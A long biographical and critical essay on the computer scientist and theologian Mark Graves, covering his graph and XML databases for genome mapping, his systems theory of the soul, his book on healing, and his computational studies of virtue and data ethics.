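# Mark Graves: from computer science and genomics to theology and AI and Faith

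## Computer science and databases for the Human Genome Project

Mark Graves is an American computer scientist and theologian. He built databases for the Human Genome Project in the 1990s and wrote a 688-page manual on database design. He earned a theology degree in Berkeley in 2005 and has also written about the soul. He later became research director of AI and Faith, a nonprofit network that brings religious traditions into AI ethics.

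### Training in artificial intelligence

Graves told AI and Faith in *#WhoWeAre Wednesday* that he became interested in AI before his teens, when he read science fiction and learned about the field from an older cousin who worked in it. His University of San Francisco profile, *Mark Graves*, lists a bachelor's degree in mathematics and computer science from the University of Miami (1985), a master's in computer science from Georgia Tech (1988), and a doctorate in computer science from the University of Michigan (1993). He also studied cognitive science at Georgia Tech, according to Routledge, which published his *Mind, Brain and the Elusive Soul* (2008).

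Graves told AI and Faith that he wrote his Michigan dissertation on knowledge representation, machine learning and natural language processing (NLP), the use of computers to analyse or produce human language, but he didn't specify his research question. His author biography in *Designing XML Databases* (Graves, 2001) says his doctorate was in "artificial intelligence and databases". The two descriptions are easy to reconcile because knowledge representation borders on both fields.

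Knowledge representation is the branch of AI that studies how to store facts and their relations so that a program can reason with them. In *What is a Knowledge Representation?*, Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993) described a representation as a surrogate, a stand-in inside the program for something outside it. They argued that the stand-in is always imperfect, so some wrong inferences are inevitable. Suppose a program's map of a chromosome records the position of each marker (a recognisable stretch of DNA that serves as a landmark) but not how sure the laboratory was of that position. The program will treat a guess and a careful measurement alike, however well it reasons.

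The semantic network is a long-standing kind of representation. Sowa (1987), in *Semantic Networks*, defined it as a graph of interconnected nodes and arcs. The nodes stand for things and the arcs for relations between them. Programmers first built such networks for AI and machine translation. Graves later built something very similar for DNA.

### What the genome project needed from computing

The Human Genome Project was an international effort from 1990 to 2003 to find all human genes and determine the complete sequence of human DNA. Much of the early work was mapping. Laboratories cloned fragments of DNA, then tried to work out the order of the clones and markers along each chromosome.

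In April 1993 the US Department of Energy, which funded part of the Human Genome Project, brought specialists to Baltimore to review the project's computing. In *Report of the Invitational DOE Workshop on Genome Informatics, 26-27 April 1993*, Waterman, Uberbacher and colleagues divided the work into data acquisition, data analysis and data management. Some of the work was keeping inventory, since a major genome centre might have to track several hundred thousand reagents, gels and other materials. The analysis was harder, because a program had to compare every clone with every other and infer their likely order from the resulting matrix. A thousand clones make almost half a million pairs, far too many to compare by hand.

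The sharpest criticism in Baltimore was of data management. Waterman and colleagues judged that every existing community database (one open to all researchers) had serious deficiencies, some caused by flawed design. They called it an embarrassment that the project could not answer a question as simple as how many genes on the long arm of chromosome 21 had been sequenced. Human gene maps were in one database and DNA sequences in others, and the group wanted each database to record how its entries related to those in the others. Databases within a single laboratory had a different problem because they had to keep up with constantly changing experimental protocols.

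In July 1994, *DOE Announces 1994 Human Genome Distinguished Postdoctoral Fellows*, in *Human Genome News*, named Graves as one of four new fellows, each with up to two years of funding and a first-year stipend of $37,500. He went to Baylor College of Medicine in Houston, with Charles Lawrence as his mentor. He planned to find new ways to represent map information and to build a foundation for genome maps in graph theory, the mathematics of nodes and the links between them. This foundation could support mapping databases with the integration that the Baltimore group had found missing. He also spent two years at Baylor as an instructor, writing software and research database systems for the project, according to the biographical sketch accompanying his tutorial *XML Databases for Bioinformatics* (2002).

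Routledge describes Graves as one of the first computer scientists to work on the Human Genome Project. That description is generous, because the project was in its fourth year when he finished his doctorate, and many people who built information systems for it had already gathered at the Baltimore meeting. However, he was the only one of the four 1994 fellows with a doctorate in computer science; two were chemists and one came from the life sciences. He can safely be called an early computer scientist on the project, but whether he was one of the first depends on who counts as a computer scientist.

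### A graph database at Baylor

Graves published the Baylor work with Ellen Bergeman and Lawrence. *A graph-theoretic data model for genome mapping databases* (1995) proposed graphs as the underlying structure for map data. *Graph database systems* (1995) reported that the three had built a database management system on that basis. They returned to the subject in *A graph conceptual model for developing human genome center databases* (1996).

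An invented map of a small stretch of chromosome shows how this kind of design works. Three markers, M1, M2 and M3, and a clone, C7, are each represented by a node, and labelled arcs represent the relations between them. An arc labelled "comes before" runs from M1 to M2, and another from M2 to M3. Arcs labelled "contains" run from C7 to M2 and from C7 to M3. The arc between M1 and M2 can also store the distance between them if a laboratory has measured it. If the laboratory knows only the order, the distance can be left out without changing anything else in the database.

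To find which clones contain a marker anywhere after M1, the program follows the "comes before" arcs from M1 as far as they lead and looks for "contains" arcs that end at the markers it reaches. It finds clone C7.

A relational database, the standard kind then and now, keeps data in tables with fixed columns. It could hold the same facts in two tables, one of neighbouring markers and one of clones and their contents. Searching anywhere along the chromosome is difficult, however, because each further step means matching the table of neighbours against itself again. This operation, called a join, takes much more computation when the data are densely connected.

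The group also had to consider the programmers who would write laboratory software on top of the graph. Laboratories were producing more data than paper notebooks could hold, and several applications often worked on the same data with conflicting needs. Many programmers preferred to work with objects, which combine data with the operations a program can perform on them. *Viewing Genome Data as Objects for Application Development* (Bergeman, Graves and Lawrence, 1995) gave a method for translating a graph into objects, each a view of part of the graph. A mapping program might treat C7 as an object with a list of markers, while a stock-control program treats it as one with a freezer shelf. Both programs use the same node, so a correction to it reaches both.

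Graves and colleagues concluded that graphs were useful for representing genome data and that a graph database was "a viable technology" for storing that data. This is a modest claim, since a viable system can still be slower than a commercial relational database. The design does not seem to have become a standard. Eight years later, in *Graph Data Management for Molecular Biology*, Olken (2003) argued that graphs could naturally capture a wide range of biological data, but he still described general-purpose graph systems as something that people ought to develop. Interest in graph databases has grown since, however, in large part because of the computation that joins require in relational databases.

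Graves told AI and Faith that he "first applied AI to genomics and molecular biology". His papers support this if AI means knowledge representation rather than machine learning. The index terms for *Graph database systems* include semantic networks. In his solo paper *Application of Knowledge Base Design Techniques to Genetic Markers* (Graves, 1995), he applied methods for designing knowledge bases, which are stores of facts that a program can reason with, to genetic markers, the landmarks of a genome map.

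### Start-ups, Berlex and *Designing XML Databases*

Graves moved from Houston to California, where he says he worked at six start-ups in two years. AI and Faith's *An Interview with Mark Graves on The Making of Moral AI* is the only source for that number, and he doesn't name the companies in it. By mid-2001 he was at Berlex Biosciences, a subsidiary of the drug company Schering AG, as solution architect for an international database project involving several companies. He said he had spent four years in industry by then, which would mean he left Baylor around 1997.

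Prentice Hall published Graves's *Designing XML Databases* in October 2001. XML is a text format that encloses pieces of data in labelled tags, which can be nested. In his tutorial for the 2002 Pacific Symposium on Biocomputing, Graves listed promises that XML would revolutionise the web and invigorate the economy, and called them "amazing expectations for a new file format". He saw a narrower use for it in biology, where many records have a flexible structure that fits poorly into rigid tables.

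The markers from the invented map can show what he meant. Suppose M1 has one name and one known position. M2 has three names, because three laboratories found it independently, and two positions. A study of inheritance in families placed M2 at 41 centimorgans, a unit of genetic distance. A comparison of overlapping clones showed only that it lies between M1 and M3, and a scientist attached a doubt to that second result. In a single table the two records look like this:

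| Marker | Name 1 | Name 2 | Name 3 | Position 1 | Method 1 | Position 2 | Method 2 | Comment on position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Ax1 | | | 34 cM | family study | | | |
| M2 | Ax2 | p44 | TR9 | 41 cM | family study | between M1 and M3 | clone overlap | order uncertain |

M1 leaves five of its eight columns empty. When a fourth laboratory finds M2 and gives it a fourth name, someone has to add a column to every marker's record in the database. A competent designer would avoid this by splitting the record into separate tables for markers, names, positions and comments. M2 then occupies seven rows across four tables, and a program has to join all four to reassemble the record. A new kind of fact may need another table.

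In XML the whole record can stay in one piece:

```xml
<marker id="M2">
  <name>Ax2</name>
  <name>p44</name>
  <name>TR9</name>
  <position method="family study" unit="cM">41</position>
  <position method="clone overlap">
    <after>M1</after>
    <before>M3</before>
    <comment>order uncertain</comment>
  </position>
</marker>
```

Adding a fourth name takes one more line. The comment is inside the position it qualifies, so the doubt stays attached to the right measurement. M1 would need only a name and a position, with no blanks.

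The online guide *XML and Databases* lists XML's built-in labels as an advantage, but notes that the format is verbose and that access is slow because a program must first parse and convert the text. The labels also give structure without meaning, so a program cannot learn from the tag "after" what it means for one marker to come after another. M1 and M3 appear in this record only as references to other records. Nesting works well for the parts of one thing, but most of a genome map consists of links between things, for which the graph that Graves had used at Baylor is a more natural form. His XML book includes a section on graph querying.

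Graves's approach let biologists keep their relational systems. The second part of the tutorial explained how to put an existing database on the web through XML. The third covered new databases that store XML documents on top of a relational system, so that one query can combine loosely structured material, such as annotations or scientific literature, with ordinary tables of sequence data.

Graves devoted a chapter of the book to storage, describing fine-grained, medium-grained and coarse-grained relational designs. Applied to M2, a fine-grained design gives each XML element its own row, which means nine rows before counting the attributes inside the tags. A medium-grained design splits the document at chosen points, perhaps at each position, which would give three rows. A coarse-grained design puts the whole document in a single field. The fine-grained version is the easiest to search by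 its parts and the slowest to reassemble. A program can retrieve the coarse-grained version in one step but has to parse it to find anything inside.

The tables in a fine-grained design can also describe elements in general, with nothing specific to markers, so the same few tables can hold any XML document. The guide *Going native* describes this as one of two basic ways to store XML in a database. The other is to design the tables around one type of document. General tables save a good deal of rebuilding in a laboratory whose protocols change every few months.

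Prentice Hall marketed the book to database professionals and web developers in general, but its extended case study came from biology. In the last chapter, Graves built a notebook system, covering its biological motivation, its users' requirements and how to scale it up. In 1995, he, Bergeman and Lawrence had started from the problem of laboratories whose data had outgrown their paper notebooks.

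Graves told AI and Faith that he worked with databases and studied theology during an "AI winter", a period when funding for the field and interest in it decline. He later returned to AI through NLP, the third subject of his dissertation.

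## Theology in Berkeley and two books on the soul and healing

Graves described computing and religion as "parallel journeys" in *Religion in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an episode of the ReligionWise podcast. He kept the two apart until his work moved towards biology and he began using AI tools to study how people think. He estimated that it took him a good 20 years to connect them.

After leaving Houston for California, Graves spent time at a Catholic spirituality centre. He told AI and Faith that the centre introduced him to Christian-Buddhist dialogue and eventually led him to study theology at the Jesuit School of Theology in Berkeley. His interviews are the only source for why he made this move. His University of San Francisco profile lists a master's in systematic and philosophical theology from the Graduate Theological Union and the Jesuit School (2005). Systematic theology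 sets out a religion's doctrines as a connected whole, and philosophical theology examines them with the methods of philosophy. The podcast's host credited him with a master's from each institution, but the profile lists a single degree under both names.

Graves wrote his thesis on the human soul and stayed in Berkeley to teach. According to the biography Routledge printed, he was visiting faculty at the Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences, where he co-taught a doctoral seminar called "Theology, the Person, and Neuroscience". He was also organising a programme in cognitive science and religion with faculty from the Graduate Theological Union and the University of California, Berkeley. By 2009 he was scholar in residence at the Jesuit School. He also taught at Santa Clara University, and taught on healing and science at the Pacific School of Religion. He told AI and Faith that he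 had taught courses on theology and science at seven institutions.

Graves named his main influences in the preface to *Insight to Heal* (Lutterworth Press, 2017), a later edition of his second theological book. Two were the American philosophers C. S. Peirce and Josiah Royce, whom he read through the Jesuit theologian Donald Gelpi. Gelpi worked on theological anthropology, the study of what a human being is in relation to God. Graves also drew on Alejandro García-Rivera's theology of beauty and the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's theory of emergence, which concerns how systems come to have properties that their parts lack on their own. García-Rivera probably also taught Graves, who told AI and Faith that one of his professors had described a "Community of the Beautiful", the title of a book by García-Rivera.

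### The argument of *Mind, Brain and the Elusive Soul*

*Mind, Brain and the Elusive Soul* (2008) discusses whether science counts against the existence of the soul. The answer depends on what "soul" means. Descartes thought of the mind as a separate thinking substance, which leaves the problem of how it moves a body. Aristotle, and later Thomas Aquinas, held that the soul is the form of the body, meaning what organises a living body. A bronze statue contains the same metal as the lump it was made from and differs only in form. An animal's form is much more than its shape, because it includes everything that makes the flesh grow, move and perceive.

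Graves restated this older view in terms of systems. A system is a set of parts that interact regularly enough to form a whole, and many scientists accept that such a whole can have properties its parts lack. Graves used information and systems theory to describe these properties. His main example is the synapse, the gap between two neurons. Relations across this seemingly empty gap give rise to a mind.

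The next step is to arrange the relations that make up a person into levels. In *Peircean Approaches to Emergent Systems in Cognitive Science and Religion*, Graves (2007) took the physical, biological, psychological and cultural levels from earlier writers. He added a subatomic level below them, where he thought ordinary mechanical causes no longer apply, and a transcendent level above them for ethics and spiritual life. The higher levels emerge from those below. He admitted that scientists cannot yet describe how minds emerge from biology, or cultures from minds, nearly as precisely as they can describe biochemistry.

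Graves reasoned that the soul is the organisation of a person and that this organisation consists of relations at all these levels, so he concluded that the soul consists of relations too. In the 2007 article, he defined the soul as "the constellation of constitutive relationships that enable real possibility". A constitutive relationship helps make a thing what it is. The words "real possibility" come from his reading of Peirce.

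### What Graves took from Peirce

Peirce sorted everything into three categories, which he called Firstness, Secondness and Thirdness. Firstness is quality or possibility, such as redness considered apart from any red object. Secondness is brute fact, and Graves's example is bumping into furniture in the dark. Thirdness is habit or regularity, such as the tendency of a dropped object to fall.

Graves used the categories to criticise cognitive science. He thought that cognitive psychology neglected Thirdness by treating general ideas as mere names, and that AI left no room for Firstness by treating the mind as a mechanism. He wanted an account of how habits create new possibilities. Practising scales until they are automatic, for example, lets a pianist improvise without having to think about every finger. For Graves the soul is this kind of possibility within habit, and it occurs at every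 level. It makes movement and breathing possible for a lifeless body, new ways of thinking possible for a body with a brain, and culture possible for an isolated person.

He also borrowed Peirce's existential graphs, a way of doing logic with diagrams. The simplest kind, alpha graphs, handles whole statements, and beta graphs add individuals and claims about some or all of them. Gamma graphs can also express possibility and necessity, and Graves wanted to use them to describe how the habits of one level give rise to a new quality at the next. Representing a person as a network of relations resembles his work on graph databases at Baylor. The article proposes this notation but contains no graph of a person, or even of a single emergent property.

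### What he took from Deacon

In *The Emergence of Transcendental Norms in Human Systems*, Graves (2009) used Deacon's three orders of emergence to justify how many levels to count and to explain what makes each one begin.

In first-order emergence, interactions even out differences and produce a new property, as when water molecules produce surface tension. In second-order emergence, a system's past affects how it develops. A snowflake grows on the crystals it already has, and if an arm melts a little, the flake grows differently and cannot return to its earlier shape. Third-order emergence adds a memory that regulates the system and can change under selection, as DNA does.

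Deacon also stressed the importance of absences. For example, a wheel turns because its hub is empty. Similarly, each place along the backbone of DNA can hold any of four bases, and a cell can read the sequence only because each place could have held a different base. Graves called such a gap a constitutive absence and looked for one at each level.

His own contribution was to combine the orders with the levels. First- and second-order emergence happen within a level, and a new level begins only with third-order emergence. This has a consequence that sounds odd at first. If early life had no molecule that stored and copied information, there was biological activity on Earth before there was a biological level. The same rule gives each higher level its own form of memory:

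| Level | What belongs to it | What carries its memory |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | particles, atoms and molecules | none named |
| Biological | cells and organisms | DNA |
| Psychological | the behaviour and mental life of individuals | networks of neurons |
| Cultural | laws, rituals, art and institutions | symbolic language |
| Transcendent | norms that hold between cultures | communities of interpretation |

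The last row draws on Royce's idea of a community of interpretation, a group of people joined over time by a shared purpose and by interpreting one another. Graves argued that when such communities meet across cultures, they can produce norms of goodness, beauty and truth that belong to no single culture. He had already presented the ethical part of this theory to a conference of systems scientists in 2006, in *The Emergence of Ethical Norms in Human Systems*.

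Graves matched three kinds of ethics to Deacon's orders. He classed universal rules such as "do not lie" as first-order because they make people's conduct more alike. He classed virtue as second-order because practising it changes how a person responds later. For the third order he used Royce's "loyalty to loyalty", a commitment to commitment itself. People who have it respect others' loyalty to causes they don't share, and resist only causes that destroy loyalty. Graves thought this could change another culture from outside. His example was nonviolent resistance, in which the resisters' endurance exposes the harm of a policy until the other society recognises the policy as a violation of its own norms.

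The scheme is ingenious, but the lower rows have much better support than the last. Biologists can isolate DNA, copy it and watch selection act on it. A shared "interpreter" that chooses among a community's readings of the world is much harder to identify, and the paper offers no test for whether one exists. Surface tension and a rule against lying may both reduce differences, but describing them alike does not show that the same process is at work. Graves acknowledged part of this, saying that he assumed the levels exist and then asked what practical difference the assumption would make.

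### Does "form" mean "information"?

Graves told AI and Faith that the form of the body, as Aquinas understood it, "roughly corresponds to what is meant by information today". The comparison is reasonable because form and information both concern how something is arranged rather than what it is made of, and neither is an extra ingredient. Aristotle would have agreed with biologists who say that an organism is more than its chemicals, by which they usually mean that the chemicals are organised.

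The difficulty is that information has a different, precise meaning in computing. In Claude Shannon's theory, it measures how many possibilities a message rules out. Each position in a DNA sequence can hold one of four bases, or at most two bits, so one copy of the human genome, with about three billion positions, holds at most about six billion bits. That number doesn't depend on what the sequence does, and a random sequence of the same length could hold as many bits and build nothing. A body also contains practically the same DNA a minute after death as a minute before, although for Aquinas the form has gone.

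In the 2007 article, Graves called Shannon's information one-dimensional and said that the soul captures something richer, the general tendencies of a system. This distinguishes a living person from a corpse, whose habitual processes have stopped even though its DNA remains. But in 2009 Graves explained the information in DNA in Shannon's sense, as the "decision" about what fills each gap. He therefore used "information" for both a measurable quantity in genetics and an unmeasured pattern of tendencies in the soul, and Shannon's mathematics does not support the second use.

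Aquinas held that a person has one substantial form, which makes the person a single thing, and that the human soul can exist after the body dies. Graves rejected substantial form because he thought it could not evolve. He described the soul as a pattern of relations among parts, and it's unclear how such a pattern could outlast all of its parts. Neither *Zygon* paper discusses survival after death. The word "constellation" doesn't explain what makes a person a single thing either, since the stars in a constellation form a group only when seen from Earth.

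The step therefore holds as a loose comparison, as Graves's own "roughly" indicates, but not as a translation of Aquinas. Graves produced a new theory of the soul that keeps the old phrase, and he continued to revise it. A 2014 paper listed on PhilPeople, *Gracing Neuroscientific Tendencies of the Embodied Soul*, models the brain's biology through the dispositional tendencies described by Peirce, Gelpi and the theologian Jonathan Edwards. Graves called this a "turn to tendency". Tendency fits the role he wanted information to play in 2007 better than information did.

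### How reviewers received it

Natalie Emmons, then a postgraduate studying religious thought at Queen's University Belfast, reviewed Graves's book for *Metapsychology* in 2008 and was not persuaded. She found it very technical and at times lost track of the main argument in the details. She also complained that it relied on philosophers and theologians and left out the psychologists and anthropologists who study how people think about religion.

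That complaint is partly about terminology. Emmons worked in the cognitive science *of* religion, which explains religious belief as a product of the mind. Graves's subtitle refers to cognitive science *and* religion, and he wanted theology to contribute to the study of the mind as well. Still, a book on how minds give rise to spirituality would have been stronger with more evidence about religious minds.

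Her other objection is more serious. Graves defined the soul in the book as "a systems constellation of constitutive relationships regardless of emergent level", and Emmons doubted that "soul" was the right word for this. She also thought that his transcendent level was just an extension of culture. She argued that ideas of the soul, like ideas of love, grow out of cultural norms. Love varies in strength and importance from one culture to another, and it can be explained without a level above culture.

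Graves does not seem to have published a direct reply. In a 2009 paper that doesn't cite Emmons, he considered whether a further level is required. He argued that all human societies generally protect life within the group, share some aesthetic preferences and distinguish shared from private views of reality. He concluded that these don't fit within the cultural level because they don't depend on any particular culture.

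This doesn't defeat her objection, because something common to all cultures may come from a level below culture, the bodies and brains that all humans share. Graves makes the same point about beauty in the same paper, where he says that the more an experience depends on shared biology and psychology, the more likely it is to cross cultures. His better evidence is the case in which one society values another's institutions even to its own detriment, which is at least a relation between cultures. But Emmons could still call that a cultural achievement.

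Other responses were more favorable. Philip Clayton, a philosopher of religion, called the book "an intriguing synthesis" in his endorsement, though he was not a neutral judge, because Graves had taken the transcendent level from Clayton's own work. A review in *ESSSAT News*, which Routledge quotes, called the thesis valid and a welcome corrective to proposals to rid theology of the soul. Hans Zollner published a two-page review of the book in Italian in *Gregorianum* in 2009, and Bradford McCall reviewed it in the *Heythrop Journal* in 2011.

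### *Insight to Heal*

In *Insight to Heal*, Graves (2013) applied the same theory to suffering. The book's origins go back to Houston, where he worked in a medical school's genomics laboratory while attending a charismatic church. He told AI and Faith that doing both "changed my perspective on healing and spirituality", but didn't say which experiences changed it, or how. The preface begins with a personal experience of healing, which he says taught him to recognise patterns in how healing came to him and to others.

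Graves's central claim is that healing creates real possibility in who a person may become, rather than restoring an earlier state. He had used the same phrase to define the soul. Someone with a permanent spinal injury can't get the old body back, but in his account that person can still heal by forming new habits and relationships that make a different life possible. He called this co-creating with God, who continues to create through nature. The theology is panentheistic, meaning that the world exists within God while God is more than the world.

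This is a useful way to think about chronic illness and grief, where a cure may not be available, but it is less convincing as a general definition. A patient who recovers from pneumonia is back where she was before, and most people would say she has healed.

Graves wrote the book partly for experienced chaplains and counsellors who have to explain their work in medical settings. Each of its three parts has four chapters, which move from experience to theological reflection, then to science, and finally to a theology of nature. The parts deal in turn with religious experience in nature, spiritual communities and beauty. Much of the science summarises the 2008 book, and he warned that newcomers might find it challenging.

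In *Beauty in the living world*, a 2009 *Zygon* article, Graves and his co-authors argued that beauty is an empirical principle of the natural world and exists outside the eye of the beholder. He went further in *Insight to Heal*, describing the unfolding world as oriented towards healing. Graves objected to scientists who prejudge nature as cold and uncaring by leaving its response to suffering out of their studies. This is a fair point about method, but it doesn't show that nature tends towards healing. Wounds close and communities care for their sick, but infections also spread by natural processes. A scientist would need to know what observation could count against such a tendency, and Graves doesn't propose one in the book's preface.

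Kelly Bulkeley, a visiting scholar at the Graduate Theological Union, where Graves had taught, called Graves's work in *Insight to Heal* "a marvel of creative synthesis" and recommended the book to therapists, ministers and nurses. Because of this shared affiliation, and because Bulkeley wrote the endorsement for the publisher, it is weaker evidence of the book's reception than an independent review.

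## Fuller and Notre Dame: virtue research and data ethics

Graves says he returned to AI in 2014, when research in the field was reviving. He told AI and Faith that, with his background, it made sense to shift his focus to AI and theology. He made this shift through psychology, in research fellowships at Fuller Theological Seminary in Pasadena and then at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana. His profiles don't date either fellowship, but papers and conference programmes give approximate dates.

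At Fuller he brought AI techniques to a joint project with the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) on care and compassion. Until then, he told ReligionWise, he had been looking for a bridge between neuroscience and spirituality. He didn't name his colleagues on the project, but an "M. Graves" wrote a 2015 conference paper, *A self for others*, with Warren Brown of Fuller, Steven Quartz of Caltech, Kevin Reimer, Gregory Peterson, Michael Spezio and others. The paper is about how people represent value for themselves and for others when they act morally. The subject and both institutions match, so this was very probably the team, and it was at work by 2015.

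### A plan to measure humility

Reimer and several of his co-authors already had a way to look for moral character in what people say. They wrote short descriptions of just, brave, caring and religious people, drawing on earlier psychological studies. A program then used latent semantic analysis (LSA) to score how closely interviews with humanitarian workers resembled each description. Graves also adopted LSA.

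LSA rests on the observation that words with similar meanings keep similar company. In an example Graves gave in a later chapter on the method, "cat" and "dog" both occur near "petting" and "feeding", while "climbing" and "fetching" tell them apart. The program counts how often each word occurs in each document of a large collection. It then uses linear algebra to compress this table of counts until a few hundred numbers represent each text. Those numbers form a vector, which one can picture as an arrow, and the arrows of texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The similarity of two texts, *a* and *b*, is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

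cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Suppose each vector has two numbers instead of hundreds, and a description of humility has the vector (4, 1). An interview with the vector (8, 2) scores 1 because it points in the same direction, even though it is twice as long. An interview with the vector (1, 4) scores 8/17, or about 0.47.

Humility suits this indirect approach, because a person who claims to be very humble gives others reason to doubt it. Many people who hid Jews during the Holocaust told interviewers they had only done what anyone would do. *Investigating Implicit Aspects of Virtue* (Van Slyke and Graves, March 2015) presented a plan to apply LSA to interviews with Holocaust rescuers, hospice workers and similar groups. James Van Slyke had been one of Reimer's co-authors. He and Graves followed Aristotle in treating humility as a habit that becomes a natural part of someone's character. They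 meant to map and cluster the results to see how these people understood themselves.

The presentation's abstract gives no sample size or findings, because the two were still competing for funding. They spoke at a forum in Milwaukee. According to the Self, Motivation & Virtue Project's *2015 Interdisciplinary Moral Forum Program* (2015), the participants included two members of each semi-finalist team. The call for proposals, *The Self, Motivation & Virtue Project*, from the Association for Psychological Science, offered about ten grants of $190,000, with full proposals due that June. The University of Oklahoma later described the work of ten teams, but its examples don't include humility. Graves's PhilPeople page still describes the study in the future tense, so it may never have gone ahead.

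### Topic models for theology

Graves told ReligionWise that while working on the Pasadena project, he realised he could use the same AI tools to understand theological texts. He went back into industry to refresh his AI skills, and later pursued the idea in *Computational Topic Models for Theological Investigations* (2022).

A topic model is a statistical method that finds groups of words which tend to occur together across many texts. It treats each text as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of words with a probability for each word. The chance that a word in text *d* is the word *w* is then a sum over all the topics *t*:

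P(w | d) = Σ P(w | t) × P(t | d)

Suppose 70 per cent of a sermon belongs to a topic in which "king" makes up 4 per cent of the words, and the other 30 per cent to a topic in which it makes up 0.1 per cent. "King" should then make up about 2.8 per cent of the sermon's words.

The program is given only the words and infers the topics from them. In one common method, it starts by assigning every word in every text to a topic at random. It then goes through the words repeatedly, tending to move each one to a topic that is already common in that text and already contains many copies of that word. Words that keep appearing together, such as "king", "throne" and "reign", gradually collect in one topic. The researcher chooses the number of topics beforehand and decides afterwards what each one means. AI and Faith illustrated its interview of Graves with a word cloud coloured by two topics that a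 program had learned from the conversation.

Graves connected these models with the work of Sallie McFague, a theologian who held that people can speak of God only in metaphors. She called a metaphor a model when it organises a set of ideas. If God is a king, for instance, people are subjects and sin is rebellion. For McFague, a metaphor always holds likeness and unlikeness in tension, since God is and is not a king, and people who forget the unlikeness mistake the model for a description. Graves proposed that computational models could extend and formalise the conceptual side of theological models, but he thought it was an open question whether they could also preserve this tension.

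A topic model on its own is much better at the first job. It could show that "king" occurs with "obey" in one century's sermons and with "servant" in another's, across more sermons than anyone could read. But it ignores word order, and programs often discard very common words such as "not", so it can fail to distinguish "God is a king" from "God is not a king". The person reading the topics has to supply the tension. Graves calls the results "computer-augmented interpretations", a phrase that allows for this human part of the work.

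### Scientists and musicians at Notre Dame

Graves was a visiting research assistant professor at Notre Dame's Center for Theology, Science, and Human Flourishing, where he wrote some of his proposals for moral AI. He told ReligionWise that he was there for a couple of years. He gave this title in his chapter on LSA, which cites a 2019 manuscript still in preparation, so he held the post around then.

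Notre Dame already had a project on virtue in science, Developing Virtues in the Practice of Science. Graves does not seem to have belonged to it from the start. The university's *Virtue in Science* lists the participants in the project's September 2016 colloquium, including the psychologists Timothy Reilly and Darcia Narvaez, the philosopher Emanuele Ratti, and Spezio, but not Graves. He did join Reilly and Narvaez in a study that compared scientists with musicians. Many of the same people worked on the project and the study, and the Templeton Religion Trust funded both.

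The team interviewed, for about an hour each, 27 laboratory scientists and 44 ensemble musicians in the United States and Britain. The scientists ranged from undergraduate assistants to tenured professors, and the musicians from amateur players to music directors. Interviewers asked what qualities a good scientist or musician has and what had drawn each person to the field. Psychologists usually have trained readers tag passages in interview transcripts, which is slow and produces disagreements.

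Graves had a program score each transcript against twelve descriptions of moral values. Reimer and his colleagues had written four of them. For the rest, the team reduced 34 virtue terms from the literature to 14 codes, then to eight descriptions that seemed to measure different things. They deleted any sentence that resembled its own description too little or another description too much. The program had learned word meanings from 11 million words of school and first-year college reading.

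The two groups differed on three of the twelve values:

| Value | Scientists' average score | Musicians' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.215 | 0.146 |
| Integrity | 0.301 | 0.269 |
| Religious | 0.201 | 0.273 |

Men and women did not differ. The two countries differed overall, but no difference on any individual value remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

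Graves suggested that honesty and integrity are prerequisites for science. He reasoned that someone with only a little scepticism can still be a reasonably good scientist, but colleagues may no longer consider a dishonest person a scientist. He argued against the simpler explanation that honesty is just more relevant to science than to music, because scientists should then also have scored higher on scepticism, and they didn't.

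The strength of his reply depends on how the descriptions are worded. The honesty description includes a warning against "fabrication", which is also the standard word for inventing data, so scientists may have scored higher partly because of their vocabulary. Running the comparison again without that sentence would show how much it affected the scores. LSA also doesn't account for grammar, so a scientist who complains about cheating rivals can score much like one who praises honest colleagues. The scores measure how closely someone's speech resembles a description of honesty, which is different from how much the speaker values honesty.

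Graves noted that the musicians performed religious music, which may account for their religious scores. He also warned that the two groups might not represent their professions, and that treating a whole interview as one text could hide differences between answers.

*Moral and Intellectual Virtues in Practices* (2022), which Graves co-wrote with Reilly, Narvaez, Keke Kaikhosroshvili and Stefanie Israel de Souza, combined this kind of analysis with human reading. Readers coded 71 interviews for honesty, integrity and trust, and 62 for the intellectual virtues of precision, imagination and creativity. The computational chapter compared responses to the interview questions and found significant differences by gender as well as by field. The earlier analysis of whole interviews had shown no gender difference, so Graves was right to worry about using whole interviews.

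The book builds on the work of the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who argued that people learn virtues by taking part in practices, shared activities with goals of their own. Reilly and Narvaez described virtue in terms of ends, ethic, emergence and excellence. A musician with the virtue of precision, for example, aims at beauty or truth in the music (ends) and is precise as a settled way of working (ethic). She develops precision in response to the demands of rehearsals and other players (emergence) and can exercise it well in an unfamiliar hall (excellence).

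Reilly and colleagues presented their evidence as support for MacIntyre's claim that practices and traditions are central to understanding the virtues, but it supports only part of that claim. Scientists and musicians talk about virtue differently, but the interviewers had asked them what makes a good scientist or a good musician, so answers tied to the practice were likely. To show that a practice forms a virtue, researchers would have to follow beginners for years and compare them with people who never took up the practice. Reilly and colleagues also acknowledged that they had engaged little with practices such as jazz and indigenous science.

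### Moral attention in data science

Ratti had worked on the virtues project too, and he and Graves extended the idea of virtue to people who build AI for healthcare. In *Cultivating Moral Attention* (2021), they objected that ethics in data science had mostly come to mean complying with shared principles. A principle such as "be fair" is little help to someone deciding how to fill a blank cell in a spreadsheet. They wanted data scientists to develop the ability to notice when a technical decision has moral consequences. They called this moral attention, and like other virtues it grows with practice.

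In a hypothetical case, a hospital wants a program that picks out patients who need follow-up care, and a data scientist has records for 10,000 people. Of these, 1,000 have no regular doctor, and half of them lack a particular blood test. Among the other 9,000, only 5 per cent lack it. The quickest way to clean the data is to delete every incomplete record. This removes only 950 people, but it cuts the share of patients without a regular doctor from 10 per cent to about 5.5. The program then has fewer examples of the people most likely to need follow-up, and will probably be less accurate for them. A data scientist with moral attention would notice this before deleting the records. She might keep them, mark the test as missing, and check the program's errors separately for each group.

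Curzer and Epstein replied in 2022 by distinguishing between protecting the disadvantaged and protecting the data. They argued that if data scientists focus on the disadvantaged at the expense of good scientific practice, they can harm everyone affected by medical science, including the disadvantaged. Graves and Ratti responded the same year in *Who Is a Good Data Scientist?*, where they used the distinction to approach the larger question of how ethics and knowledge are related in science.

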